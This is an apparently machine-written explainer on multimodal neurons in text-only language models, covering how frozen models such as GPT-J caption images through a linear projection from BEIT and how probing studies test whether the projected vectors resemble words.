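# Multimodal neurons in language models trained only on text

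## How can a language model that has only read text be given a picture?

A language model predicts the next token, a word or a piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Many such models are trained only on text and cannot take pixels as input. But since 2021 researchers have fed pictures to these models without changing any of their weights, and they call a model used this way a frozen language model. A separate network, the image encoder, turns the picture into a list of vectors. A small learned map, the projection, converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words, and the language model then writes a caption.

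In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) examined one of these systems and found single neurons in the text model that respond to particular things in a picture and push the output towards matching words. For example, neuron 9058 in layer 12, whose weights all came from training on text, is most active on image regions containing water and promotes words such as "swim" and "fishes".

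They called such units multimodal neurons, a name that Goh, Olah and colleagues had already used in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) for units in CLIP, an OpenAI vision system that learns from images and their captions. The best known of these, described in OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, responds to a photo of a spider, the comic-book character Spider-Man and an image of the written word "spider". CLIP receives the word as pixels and can recognize lettering in pictures. OpenAI could make it classify a dog as a piggy bank by activating a "finance" neuron that responds to a string of dollar signs. Such units are less surprising in CLIP, which was trained to match pictures to words. From here on, "multimodal neuron" means a unit in the language model, which was trained without images.

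### One picture, from pixels to caption

The system whose internals Schwettmann and colleagues examined comes from *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022), in which Merullo, Castricato and colleagues presented a method they named LiMBeR. Its image encoder is BEIT, a network that learned by filling in hidden parts of images, without labels or captions. Its language model is GPT-J, which has about six billion weights. According to the model card, EleutherAI's *GPT-J 6B*, it learned from 402 billion tokens of the Pile, a text collection.

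Software resizes the picture to 224 by 224 pixels. BEIT divides it into 196 square patches of 16 by 16 pixels, 14 across and 14 down, and outputs a vector of 1,024 numbers for each patch. The projection, a single matrix $P$, multiplies each vector separately and turns it into a vector of 4,096 numbers, the width of GPT-J's input.

GPT-J normally gets its input vectors from a lookup table with one row for each of its 50,257 tokens. The projected vectors can lie anywhere in the same 4,096-dimensional space as those rows and need not match any of them. Merullo and colleagues call the sequence of projected vectors an image prompt.

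After the image prompt come three ordinary tokens, "A picture of", so the full input is 199 vectors. *MAGMA* (Eichenberg, Black and colleagues, 2021), whose system also feeds projected images into GPT-J, reports that adding this phrase raised the system's score on a standard captioning test from 7.5 to 57.1. The score, CIDEr, measures how well a caption's wording agrees with captions that people wrote. Presumably the phrase makes a caption the likely continuation, where otherwise almost any kind of text could follow.

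GPT-J now assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Schwettmann and colleagues append the most probable token to the input, run the model again, and repeat until they have a caption.

For this to work someone has to train $P$. Merullo and colleagues did so on Conceptual Captions, a set of about three million captioned images. For an image prompt $x_1, \dots, x_{196}$ and a true caption $y$, training adjusts $P$ to increase

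$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{l} \log p(y_l \mid x_1, \dots, x_{196}, y_1, \dots, y_{l-1}),$$

the log-probability that GPT-J gives to each caption token, given the picture and the tokens before it. The error signal passes backwards through all of GPT-J's layers to reach $P$, and only $P$ changes. So although GPT-J learns nothing, its fixed neurons shape what $P$ learns. Training can steer the projected vectors towards directions that already set off useful neurons.

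### Inside the language model

GPT-J is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It keeps one running vector at each of the 199 positions, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At position $i$, layer $\ell$ performs the update

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell},$$

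where $a$ is the output of the layer's attention block and $m$ the output of its feed-forward block, or MLP. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless some later layer cancels it. After the last layer a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into one score per token, the logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

Attention moves information only from earlier positions to later ones. GPT-J predicts the first caption word from the position of the word "of", where the vector starts out as only the table entry for "of". Any information about the picture must reach that vector through attention, either directly from the 196 image positions or by way of "A" and "picture".

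The MLP moves nothing between positions. It takes the vector at one position and computes

$$m_i^{\ell} = W_{out}^{\ell}\, \mathrm{GELU}\left(W_{in}^{\ell}\, h_i^{\ell-1}\right).$$

The formula leaves out biases and a normalisation step. $W_{in}$ turns the 4,096 numbers into 16,384. GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. $W_{out}$ then maps the result back to 4,096 numbers. An MLP neuron is one of the 16,384 intermediate numbers, together with the weights in $W_{in}$ that produce it and the weights in $W_{out}$ that multiply it.

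In a standard transformer, the MLP reads the residual stream after the same layer's attention has added to it, but in GPT-J both blocks read the same vector, $h^{\ell-1}$, and run in parallel. This is done purely for speed. *GPT NeoX 20B*, the paper on a later model with the same arrangement, reports a 15% throughput gain in GPT-J's codebase. As a result, any information about a picture that attention brings to a position in layer 14 reaches the MLP neurons at that position only in layer 15.

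### A neuron as a key and a value

The matrix formula hides how simple a single neuron is. Write $k_n$ for neuron $n$'s input weights and $v_n$ for its output weights, both vectors of 4,096 numbers. The MLP's output is then a plain sum over neurons:

$$m = \sum_{n} A_n v_n, \qquad A_n = \mathrm{GELU}(k_n \cdot h).$$

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, interpret a neuron as a kind of memory. Its input weights are a key, $k_n$, and the more closely the residual stream aligns with $k_n$, the larger the activation $A_n$. Its output weights are a value, which the neuron adds to the stream in proportion to $A_n$.

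"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examined which text activates individual neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, the researchers collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. For example, a neuron in layer 6 responded to military text ending in "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 responded to text about television shows. Patterns in the lower layers mostly concerned surface wording, such as a shared last word, while those in the upper layers more often concerned a topic.

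The values are harder to read. The usual trick is to multiply a value by the unembedding, as if it were a final residual-stream vector, and see which words come out on top. If $u_w$ is the unembedding's row for word $w$, the neuron's direct effect on that word's logit is

$$u_w \cdot (A_n v_n) = A_n \,(u_w \cdot v_n).$$

The factor in brackets is fixed for each neuron, and the activation scales it for a given input. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) had annotators examine the top 30 words for a sample of values. In GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, 37% of these words belonged to a recognisable concept, against 16% for random vectors. One value promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi". In the Wikipedia model, the corresponding figures were 55.1% and 22.7%.

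That is well above chance, but the annotators could still name no concept for most of GPT-2's top words. The 2020 experiments are a second reason for caution. In layers 1 to 10, the top word of a value almost never matched the word that followed the neuron's strongest trigger text. In higher layers the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is thousands of times the chance rate but still low. Geva and colleagues suggest that lower layers may not use the same vector space as the output, in which case the unembedding is the wrong way to turn their values into words.

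A layer's output also depends on many neurons at once. In the Wikipedia model, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every value in it. A neuron that promotes "horse" contributes one term to a very long sum. When the input is a picture, a neuron active at an image patch writes to a position from which GPT-J predicts no caption word. Its contribution can reach the caption only through attention in later layers, which the formula for the direct effect does not describe.

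GPT-J has 28 layers of 16,384 neurons, or 458,752 neurons in total. Their input and output weights number about 3.8 billion, about 62% of the model's weights. The projection has $1{,}024 \times 4{,}096$ weights, or about 4.2 million, which is exactly as many as 512 of those neurons have. It is linear and handles each patch separately. It can rotate, stretch and mix the features that BEIT supplies for a patch, but it cannot apply a threshold or compare one patch with another, so any such step has to happen in BEIT or GPT-J.

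### What earlier systems trained

The approach goes back to Frozen, a system that Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021). They trained an image encoder from scratch by sending the error signal through a fixed seven-billion-weight language model. On a test of questions about pictures, Frozen got 29.5% right without any examples, compared with 24.0% for a version whose language model was fine-tuned. The researchers attributed the difference to the small number of captions compared with the amount of text the language model had learned from.

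Frozen also gave an early sign that a model could apply knowledge from text to a picture. When asked who invented the object in a photo of an aeroplane, it named the Wright brothers. Its training captions used general words such as "person" instead of proper names, so the name must have come from the language model's earlier training on text. But a control version that saw only blacked-out images still scored 26.2% on the question test, not far below Frozen itself. A language model can guess a lot about a picture from the question alone, which is a constant risk in this kind of work.

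MAGMA, from Eichenberg and colleagues, replaced the encoder with CLIP's and added adapters, small trainable modules inserted between the parts of GPT-J. GPT-J's original weights stayed fixed, but the adapters changed the computation around them, so MAGMA is poorly suited to studying what the text model's own neurons do. LiMBeR trained only the projection and still produced captions competitive with MAGMA's, at least with encoders that had some linguistic supervision, meaning any use of words in their training. Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried (2023), in *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs*, likewise kept both large networks fixed. Their system, FROMAGe, can also respond with pictures, which it retrieves from a collection using two more linear maps and one new token that stands for an image.

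| System | Language model | Image encoder | Vectors per image | What training changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, Tsimpoukelli and colleagues | 7-billion-weight model | NF-ResNet-50, from scratch | 2 | The encoder and its linear map |
| MAGMA, Eichenberg and colleagues | GPT-J | CLIP | 49 or 144 | The encoder, its linear map and the adapters |
| LiMBeR with BEIT, Merullo and colleagues | GPT-J | BEIT | 196 | The projection |
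| FROMAGe, Koh and colleagues | OPT-6.7B | CLIP | 1 | Three linear maps and one token's embedding |

Only the image encoder in the third row, BEIT, was trained without text. CLIP was trained on captions, and so was Frozen's encoder, by way of the language model. If a CLIP vector activates a "horse" neuron in GPT-J, CLIP may already have linked the picture to the word, which BEIT could not have done.

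In 2023, Koh and colleagues wrote that most leading language models learned from text alone. The leading models of 2026 also learn from images, so the frozen set-up is now mainly an experimental tool.

### Molyneux's question

In 1688 the Irish natural philosopher William Molyneux asked John Locke in a letter whether someone blind from birth, who had learned to tell a globe from a cube by touch and then gained sight, could tell which was which by looking, before touching either. Locke thought not. *Many Molyneux Questions* interprets Locke as holding that touch and sight give separate ideas of a sphere, so having the first doesn't help with the second.

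In *The newly sighted fail to match seen with felt*, Held, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2011) tested the question with people who were born with treatable blindness and had just had their sight restored. The participants felt an object and then tried to pick it out by eye. The objects were large shapes on a plain white background, so that blurred vision or trouble separating an object from its surroundings would not explain a failure. Participants could not immediately recognize by sight what they had felt, but the ability developed quickly. Discover's *When the Blind Can Suddenly See* reports a later success rate of about 80%, and the neuroscientist Alvaro Pascual-Leone's view that the change came too fast for the brain to have rewired itself much.

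Schwettmann and colleagues describe LiMBeR with BEIT as the machine analogue of Molyneux's case, since the language model was trained without images and the image encoder without text. The projection that connects them, however, was trained on about three million captioned pictures. A strict version of the test would connect BEIT to GPT-J through a map that no caption had influenced. There is no reason to expect sensible output from such a map, because the two networks' vectors differ in length and their axes are unrelated. The trained system is closer to Held's participants some days after surgery, when they had been able to compare what they saw with what they felt. Nobody could say which connections had changed in the participants during that time, whereas in LiMBeR only the projection's 4.2 million weights changed.

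## How much of a picture gets through a single linear map?

In principle, a single linear map can pass on everything the image encoder supplies. BEIT represents each patch as 1,024 numbers and the projection turns them into 4,096, so unless the trained matrix maps some directions to zero, anyone who has it could recover BEIT's output from a projected vector. In practice, the limits are what BEIT picked up from the image and what GPT-J can do with vectors that no text ever produced.

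Merullo and colleagues built LiMBeR to test the strong hypothesis that the concepts a language model learns from text and those an image encoder learns from pictures are equivalent up to a linear transformation. If this held exactly, one matrix would map the encoder's vector for a concept such as "horse" to GPT-J's vector for the same concept. They tested this indirectly, by training a linear projection on captions and reading what GPT-J wrote. Good captions are not enough to confirm the hypothesis, because GPT-J applies 28 layers of non-linear processing after the projection.

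The team also compared the encoders with GPT-J more directly, using photos of ten kinds of animal from COCO, a collection of everyday photos with captions written by people. They measured which animals each encoder represents as similar from the photos and which GPT-J represents as similar from the captions, and found very little correlation between the two. They doubt the measure rather than the hypothesis, partly because BEIT also scored as unusually similar to a network with random weights.

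### Encoders that saw different amounts of language

The main experiment keeps GPT-J fixed and varies how much linguistic supervision the image encoder received in training. BEIT received none, while CLIP learned from full captions. NF-ResNet50 learned to sort photos into the classes of ImageNet, a large labelled image collection. Its training included no sentences, but the classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a tree, so the training rewarded separating things that English names separately.

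The experiments also used versions of BEIT and NF-ResNet50 with random weights as controls, to show how GPT-J does when the encoder has learned nothing about images. Another control was a BEIT fine-tuned with class labels for the image collection used in its original training.

For each encoder, the team trained a new projection for 15,000 steps of 2,048 examples each. That is about 31 million examples, or roughly ten passes through Conceptual Captions. The training took under two days on 16 GPUs. The table shows the results, with a dash where Merullo and colleagues reported none.

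| Encoder | Linguistic supervision | COCO captions, CIDEr-D | COCO captions, CLIPScore | Questions answered, four examples given | Animals named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEIT, random weights | None | 5.2 | 48.8 | – | – |
| NF-ResNet50, random weights | None | 4.8 | 49.5 | 37.4% | 0.4% |
| BEIT | None | 22.3 | 63.6 | 31.7% | 13% |
| NF-ResNet50 | Class labels | 36.2 | 68.9 | 39.2% | 43% |
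| BEIT, fine-tuned | Class labels | 51.0 | 74.2 | – | – |
| CLIP | Captions | 54.9 | 76.2 | 40.3% | 59% |
| No image | – | – | – | 37.0% | – |

CIDEr-D is a variant of CIDEr, which scores a caption's wording. CLIPScore uses a CLIP model to measure how well a caption fits the image, so a caption that calls a pool a lake can still get some credit.

BEIT's captions are far better than those from an encoder with random weights, so some image content passes from a network trained without text to a language model trained only on text. The most informative comparison is between BEIT and a version fine-tuned on class labels, because the architecture, number of image vectors, projection size and language model are the same. Fine-tuning raises CIDEr-D from 22.3 to 51.0. A single matrix can therefore carry enough information for captions nearly as good as CLIP's, provided the encoder has learned to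 separate the categories that people name.

Linguistic supervision doesn't explain the whole ranking, though. Fine-tuned BEIT and NF-ResNet50 both learned from class labels, yet they are 15 points apart. Fine-tuned BEIT had many more classes to learn, and it gives GPT-J 196 vectors per image, while NF-ResNet50 gives two. Merullo and colleagues lacked the computing power to control for the number of vectors. They expected it not to affect the comparison strongly, citing the Frozen experiments, which had tried a small range of lengths. Plain BEIT also gives 196 vectors but did worse than NF-ResNet50, which if anything strengthens the case that linguistic supervision matters.

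Training more than the projection helped little. Tuning NF-ResNet50 as well gave a score of 35.3, compared with 36.2 for training the projection alone. The team's retrained MAGMA, which has adapters and a tuned encoder, scored 47.5, compared with 54.9 for frozen CLIP.

### Worse than no picture at all

In the question-answering test, GPT-J sees four solved examples, each with its picture, and then a new picture and question. It answers 31.7% correctly with BEIT, which is worse than the 37.0% it gets with no images at all. Even the random NF-ResNet50 does better than BEIT. Merullo and colleagues suggest that BEIT's vectors lack the kind of detail that corresponds to word categories.

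Their breakdown by question type supports a more mixed reading. BEIT raises accuracy from 22% to 36.6% on questions beginning "what sport is", and from 10.2% to 16.8% on "what animal is". But it does much worse than no image where a guess from the text alone does well, such as on "how many" questions, where it lowers accuracy from 33.6% to 18.8%. CLIP also does worse than no image on "how many" questions, at 23.3%, and on questions beginning "is this a".

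So BEIT's vectors give GPT-J some information about the picture but also interfere with its guesses. The interference may be partly due to the number of vectors. Five pictures add 980 vectors to the input with BEIT and only ten with NF-ResNet50, and ten meaningless vectors presumably interfere less than 980 would. If so, the random NF-ResNet50 is a poor baseline for BEIT on this test, but there is no result for a random BEIT that would test this.

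### The right kind of animal

To find out what BEIT does transfer, the team had GPT-J caption about 37,000 photos of 50 kinds of animal and counted a caption as correct if it named the animal. Captions were correct 59% of the time with CLIP, 43% with NF-ResNet50, 13% with BEIT and 0.4% with the random network. The absolute figures are probably too low for every encoder, because the software checked captions one word at a time and no encoder got a single polar bear or blue whale right.

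When a caption failed to name the animal, its closest word had an average Wu-Palmer similarity of about 0.8 to the correct name for all three trained encoders. Wu-Palmer similarity measures how close two words are in the WordNet tree, with 1 for identical meanings. BEIT's captions are wrong much more often, but their errors are no further from the correct animal on this measure.

This is less impressive than it sounds, since an animal picked at random from the list scores 0.76. (The random network scores 0.64, presumably because many of its captions mention no animal.) A second measure separates the encoders better. Each animal comes with 85 annotated properties, such as stripes, claws or living in the jungle, and the team scored how well the properties of the animals mentioned in the captions matched those of the animal in the photo. Random picks scored 0.71, BEIT 0.89, NF-ResNet50 0.96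 and CLIP 0.98. Captions that name the right animal count here too, which helps CLIP most, so BEIT's 0.89 comes largely from animals that were wrong but similar. Merullo and colleagues write in their abstract that all three encoders transfer property information equally well, but by these scores BEIT does so slightly less well than the other two.

The same pattern appears outside the animal photos. For common nouns in COCO captions, GPT-J produced the exact word less often with BEIT than with the other two encoders, but in four of five noun categories its nearest word was about as close in meaning. Shown a bus, for example, it might name another vehicle. This result is stronger than the one from the animal photos because the chance level for similarity in meaning was only about 0.4.

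Merullo and colleagues favour the explanation that BEIT learned by filling in hidden patches of images, a task that doesn't require telling apart similar-looking things with different names. A map of BEIT's vectors shows animals grouped by features such as living in water or having flippers, whereas the vectors from CLIP and NF-ResNet50 form a tight cluster for each species.

To check that the projection was not the bottleneck, the team also trained linear classifiers directly on the encoders' outputs. The classifiers trained on BEIT's outputs usually did worse than those trained on the other two encoders' outputs, and when an encoder represented a category clearly, the captions generally reflected it. But BEIT trailed by about as much on broad categories as on specific ones, which the explanation based on coarse properties does not predict.

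### How much does GPT-J fill in by itself?

A caption can also be right about details that GPT-J didn't get from the picture. Merullo and colleagues use the term "LM runoff" for cases where GPT-J correctly identifies a beach, then adds "building a sandcastle" because such words often follow "the beach". If there happens to be a sandcastle, the caption makes it seem that more of the picture got through than actually did.

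They consider the problem small and point to the test without images as a further control. The random encoders are a similar control for captions, showing that knowing how captions usually sound yields a CIDEr-D of only about 5. But neither control really detects runoff, because runoff starts from something that GPT-J did get from the picture. Even in the animal test, open water might be enough to prompt "dolphin", which BEIT's captions got right 37% of the time. Runoff is least likely to affect the first noun of a caption, which is the word Schwettmann and colleagues later used to score their neurons.

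### Were BEIT's captions on par with CLIP's?

Schwettmann and colleagues, citing Merullo and colleagues, write that LiMBeR with BEIT produces COCO captions "on par with using CLIP as a visual encoder". The published scores do not support this. On CLIPScore, BEIT gets 63.6 and CLIP 76.2, which puts BEIT about halfway between its own random version and CLIP. On CIDEr-D, BEIT gets 22.3 and CLIP 54.9, which puts BEIT about a third of the way. CLIPScore might be biased toward captions made from CLIP's own features, but CIDEr-D doesn't use CLIP and shows the wider gap.

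The phrase probably comes from a note to the original results table, where Merullo and colleagues describe BEIT as on par with the other models on CLIPScore, which is generous even for that metric alone.

The difference matters for the neuron study because it used the same trained system that these scores describe. *Supplemental Material for Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports that the researchers used the existing BEIT projection instead of training their own. They looked for neurons that promote a noun GPT-J wrote, and with BEIT that noun will often name a near relative of what is in the photo, so a neuron can be a real cause of the word "horse" in a caption for a photo of a cow.

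### The same recipe with newer models

*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart. The researchers connected three frozen language models to three frozen image encoders and trained only the map between them, a small three-layer network instead of a single matrix. Two of the encoders, CLIP and SigLIP, had learned from images with captions, and the third, DINOv2, from images alone. GPT-4o then rated the models' captions for 300 images on a scale from 1 to 10.

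| Language model | CLIP | SigLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 6.60 | 6.75 | 4.30 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 6.79 | 6.95 | 4.46 |
| Qwen2-7B | 7.08 | 6.77 | 4.54 |

LiMBeR's ranking holds in all three models. The encoder trained without linguistic supervision works, but clearly less well. For comparison, Qwen2-VL, whose makers also trained the language model on images, scores 8.5. Krojer and colleagues tried a purely linear map with one pair of models, but they tested only whether the projected vectors resemble words, not caption quality.

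CLIP and DINOv2 also learned from different image collections, so language might not be the cause of the gap. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) compared CLIP with DINO, an earlier relative of DINOv2, after training both on the same data. Language supervision still improved fine-grained classification, consistent with the effect of fine-tuning on BEIT. The exact form of that supervision seemed to matter little, since replacing CLIP's text encoder with a pretrained language model of seven billion weights slightly lowered the average score on questions about images.

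Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, used a strictly linear map to join CLIP to Gemma-2-2b-it, a Google model with about two billion weights. They trained the map on 595,000 captioned images and then on 665,000 examples of instructions and questions. On GQA, a test of questions about photos, their system got 39.6% right, against 62.0% for LLaVA-1.5, a larger system whose language model was not frozen. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a given object is in the picture, their system got 72.6%, against 87% for LLaVA-1.5. It answered yes for 85% of the objects that were present, but about a third of its yes answers were wrong. They report no caption scores, so their results can't be compared directly with LiMBeR's.

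In the largest test so far, *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) trained a non-linear projector of about 50 million weights between a frozen image encoder and GLM-5.2, a frozen text model with 743 billion weights. On MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with images, GLM-5.2 scored 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without. Nemotron-3-Ultra, an unrelated model with 550 billion weights, reached 56.9%. This setting is much easier than BEIT's because the encoder came from Kimi K2.6, a model that already handles images, and training started from a converted copy of Kimi's projector.

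With the encoder and training recipe fixed, larger language models made better use of the same pictures, up to a point. Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion weights scored 31.9%, 41.3%, 45.3% and 43.4% on MMMU-Pro. Scores on BLINK, a test of basic visual perception, varied much less. On its single-image tasks, the smallest Qwen3 model scored 44.4% and GLM-5.2 scored 50.9%, where guessing gives about 42%. As with BEIT, a picture could make answers worse. When asked to compare how light or dark two surfaces were, GLM-5.2 scored 14.1 points lower with the image than without it.

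On BLINK questions that need several images, vision added only 1.8 points. Lee and colleagues' training data had contained only single images, so they trained the projector further on 1,000 examples of one skill at a time. Accuracy at finding the same point in two photos rose from 26.2% to 56.4%, with GLM-5.2 and the encoder still frozen. The encoder must already have been supplying the necessary detail, which the projector had not learned to pass on usefully from GPT-style caption and question training.

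## Does the projection already turn the picture into words?

GPT-J could write "horse" under a photo of a horse in two ways. The projection might turn each patch into a vector close to GPT-J's own input vector for a word like "horse", "grass" or "sky". GPT-J would then process the picture much as it processes a jumbled list of words. Or the projected vectors might not resemble the input vector for any word, and GPT-J's layers would have to turn them into words.

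A multimodal neuron translates a picture into words if it fires on a vector unlike any word and then promotes a word such as "horse". If the projection has already produced something close to the vector for "horse", the neuron is only responding as it would to text. Schwettmann and colleagues concluded that the translation happens inside GPT-J. Later studies, all on other models, disagree about how much of a picture is readable as words when it enters the language model, with figures ranging from about 2% of patches to well over half.

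### The nearest-token test

Schwettmann and colleagues took 1,000 random photos from COCO and ran each one through BEIT and the projection. They compared each projected vector $x$ with GPT-J's input vector $e_w$ for every token $w$, using cosine similarity,

$$\cos(x, e_w) = \frac{x \cdot e_w}{\lVert x \rVert\, \lVert e_w \rVert},$$

which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. They kept the five nearest tokens for each patch. If the projection produced word-like vectors, those tokens should describe the picture. As a baseline, the team did the same with 1,000 random vectors.

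GPT-J captioned one of the photos, of a snowboarder on a snowy slope, "A person jumping on the ice." The nearest tokens for one patch of the photo are "nav", "GY", "+++", "done" and "Sets", and for another they are "heels", "merits", "flames", "platform" and "fledged". For a random vector, they are "Greek", "eph", "jobs", "phylogen" and "TM".

To check this on all 1,000 photos, the team used two automatic scores. CLIPScore, which Merullo's team had used on captions, measures how well a text fits a picture. BERTScore compares one text with another, here the tokens with human-written captions. It uses the language model BERT to give each token a vector that reflects its context, pairs each token with the most similar one in the other text, and averages the similarities. A near-synonym therefore gets some credit.

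| Text | CLIPScore | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens nearest to random vectors | 19.22 | .3286 |
| Tokens nearest to projected vectors | 19.17 | .3291 |
| GPT-J's captions | 23.62 | .5251 |
| Nouns from human captions, five per photo | 27.89 | .4470 |

Even random vectors score above zero on both measures, so their scores are the baseline. (These CLIPScores are much lower than those in the LiMBeR experiments, apparently because they leave out the usual multiplication by 2.5. With it, 19.2 becomes 48, about what LiMBeR scored with random encoders.) BERTScore also penalises lists. The human nouns are correct by construction but still score below GPT-J's captions, which are often wrong. A perfect list of tokens would therefore probably score about .45, while the projected vectors score no better than random ones.

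The team also compared the full distributions of CLIPScores with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Its statistic, $D$, is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. $D$ was .037 between projected and random vectors, with $p > .5$. With 1,000 scores on each side, a $D$ of about .06 would have been significant at the 5% level. $D$ was above .9 between projected vectors and human nouns.

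### What the test could have missed

The projected vectors can be distinguished from random ones by their tokens, though not by their scores. Among the 35 patches listed for the snowboarder, "+++" appears in six lists and "GY" in four, whereas no token appears for more than one random vector. The projected vectors must share some direction that brings them close to the same odd tokens. GPT-J's output also referred to a person and ice, which must have come from information in these vectors, either directly or as a guess from something else in them.

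A vector can also point towards a word without having it among its five nearest tokens. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any given token's vector is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. GPT-J has 50,257 tokens, so a random vector's five nearest tokens will have cosines above roughly 0.058 by chance. Suppose a patch vector has a cosine of 0.05 with "horse". That is more than three standard deviations above chance, and "horse" would rank about 35th out of 50,257, but the test would miss it. The exact rank means little, because the calculation assumes that token vectors point evenly in all directions, and real ones don't.

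GPT-J never computes which token is nearest to an input vector. A neuron responds to $k_n \cdot h$, and its key $k_n$ need not resemble any row of the input table. If every patch showing a horse had a large component along $k_n$, the neuron could detect horses even if the nearest tokens to those patches' vectors were all nonsense.

Verma, Choi and colleagues (2024) show in *Cross-Modal Projection in Multimodal LLMs Doesn't Really Project Visual Attributes* that a picture's projected vectors can carry much more information than the language model puts into words. They used LLaVA-1.5, which joins CLIP to a language model that its makers had already tuned on images, and trained a small classifier on the average of each picture's projected vectors. On photos of 17 kinds of leaf disease, the classifier reached an F1 score of .57, where 1 is perfect, while LLaVA itself reached .11 when asked to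 name the disease.

Verma and colleagues then trained the projection further on the leaf photos while holding the language model fixed. LLaVA's score doubled to .22, but the classifier's fell to .41. Scores moved in the same directions for textures, skin diseases and disaster photos, and when the team tuned the language model as well. The team infers that the language model identifies the visual attributes, even when its weights are fixed. Another explanation is that the projection moved some of the content out of directions that suited a new classifier and into directions that the language model could already use. Despite the paper's title, the experiment didn't measure how close the vectors are to text.

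In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) found evidence that the vectors carry information about specific objects. They also studied LLaVA-1.5, using photos with one small object of interest. They replaced the projected vectors for the object's patches and the patches next to them, about 33 of 576, with an average image vector. In 72% of cases, LLaVA's description then no longer mentioned the object. Replacing 40 random vectors had this effect in only 2% of cases. So the identity of an object enters the language model through the vectors at the object's location, whether or not those vectors can be read as words.

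Averaging could also hide readable patches if they are rare. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) applied the same five-nearest-tokens probe to LLaVA-1.5 and found an object's exact name for only about 2% of the patches inside its bounding box. If BEIT's patches were readable at the same rate, the readable ones would raise an image's mean CLIPScore by less than 0.2 points, even if each scored as well as five human nouns.

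Schwettmann and colleagues partly anticipated this by comparing the highest BERTScores as well as the means, and again found no difference. But the maximum of nearly 200 noisy scores is a crude measure, and a list with one correct word among four fragments might not stand out. For the snowboarder, the best listed patch scored .37 with "oily", "stant", "cement", "Caribbean" and "Nad", and one of the random vectors also scored .37, with "Rez", "song", "LEGO", "Login" and "pot".

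Fan and colleagues' findings may also explain the repeated tokens. About 40% of LLaVA's projected vectors are nearly the same from one photo to the next. The nearest tokens to two groups of them are the fragments "igh" and "jav", which are about as uninformative as "GY". Most of the 40% are what the researchers call dead tokens. Removing these raised LLaVA's average benchmark score from 52.7 to 53.7, while removing an equal number of other image vectors lowered it to 50.1. BEIT's projected vectors may include a similar group, which would put nonsense into the average whatever the other patches contained.

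### A more sensitive use of the input table

Yu and Ananiadou (*Understanding Multimodal LLMs*, 2024) avoided the cut-off at five tokens. They asked LLaVA for the colour of an animal in a photo, then ranked every token by its match with the projected vectors and checked how high the correct colour and animal placed. LLaVA's language model began as Vicuna, a text-only chat model.

The reported mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the correct word's position) was .455 for the correct colour, equivalent to ranking about second, compared with .013 for a random colour. For the correct animal it was .076, equivalent to ranking about 13th, compared with .0003 for a random animal. An animal's name would therefore often fall outside the top five, even though it ranks far above almost all other words.

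These figures describe only the 20 patches that contributed most to the correct answer. At random patches, the scores for the right colour and animal were .003 and .004. Choosing patches by how much they help the answer presumably favours readable ones, so the results show that some projected vectors in LLaVA lie near suitable words, but not how many.

### Words that appear in later layers

A different probe, the logit lens, applies the unembedding to the residual stream at a middle layer and reads off the highest-scoring token. Neo and colleagues used it on LLaVA-1.5 with 170 photos of large objects. At the best layer for each photo, an average of 23.7% of the object's patches gave the object's name. That layer was, on average, about the 26th of 33. Some patches gave finer detail, such as "diam", presumably for "diamond", on a patterned sweater.

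Qwen2-VL, which has a different connector between its encoder and language model, showed the same pattern but reached only 6.5%, again in a late layer. Neo and colleagues accepted from earlier work that the vectors mean nothing when decoded at the input, and traced what happened to them afterwards.

*Encoded but Unused* (2026) gives a similar example from LLaVA. Image patches of a plate decode to nothing useful in early layers and to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers onward. Because the picture comes before the question in the model's input, these words can't depend on what the user asked.

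Better logit lens results in late layers don't by themselves show that the model is gradually translating the picture into words. The unembedding suits vectors that are nearly ready for output, so the logit lens would be expected to work better in late layers even if the content had been there from the start. The logit lens can also produce the next word instead of the current one. When Krojer and colleagues showed one of their models a picture of written text and probed the patch containing "couch", the logit lens gave "potato".

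The logit lens can also miss content in late layers. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), the lens mostly produced commas, articles and prepositions for image patches at layers 26 to 28. After the researchers removed a component associated with text in general, it produced words such as "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck" for the same patches. The vectors already contained information about the objects, but a stronger signal had masked it.

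### Vectors that resemble the middle of a sentence

Krojer and colleagues argue that both of these probes compare image vectors with the wrong thing. "Horse" has a single vector in the input table, but a few layers into the model its vector also reflects the sentence around it. Their method, LatentLens, compares image vectors with these contextual vectors instead.

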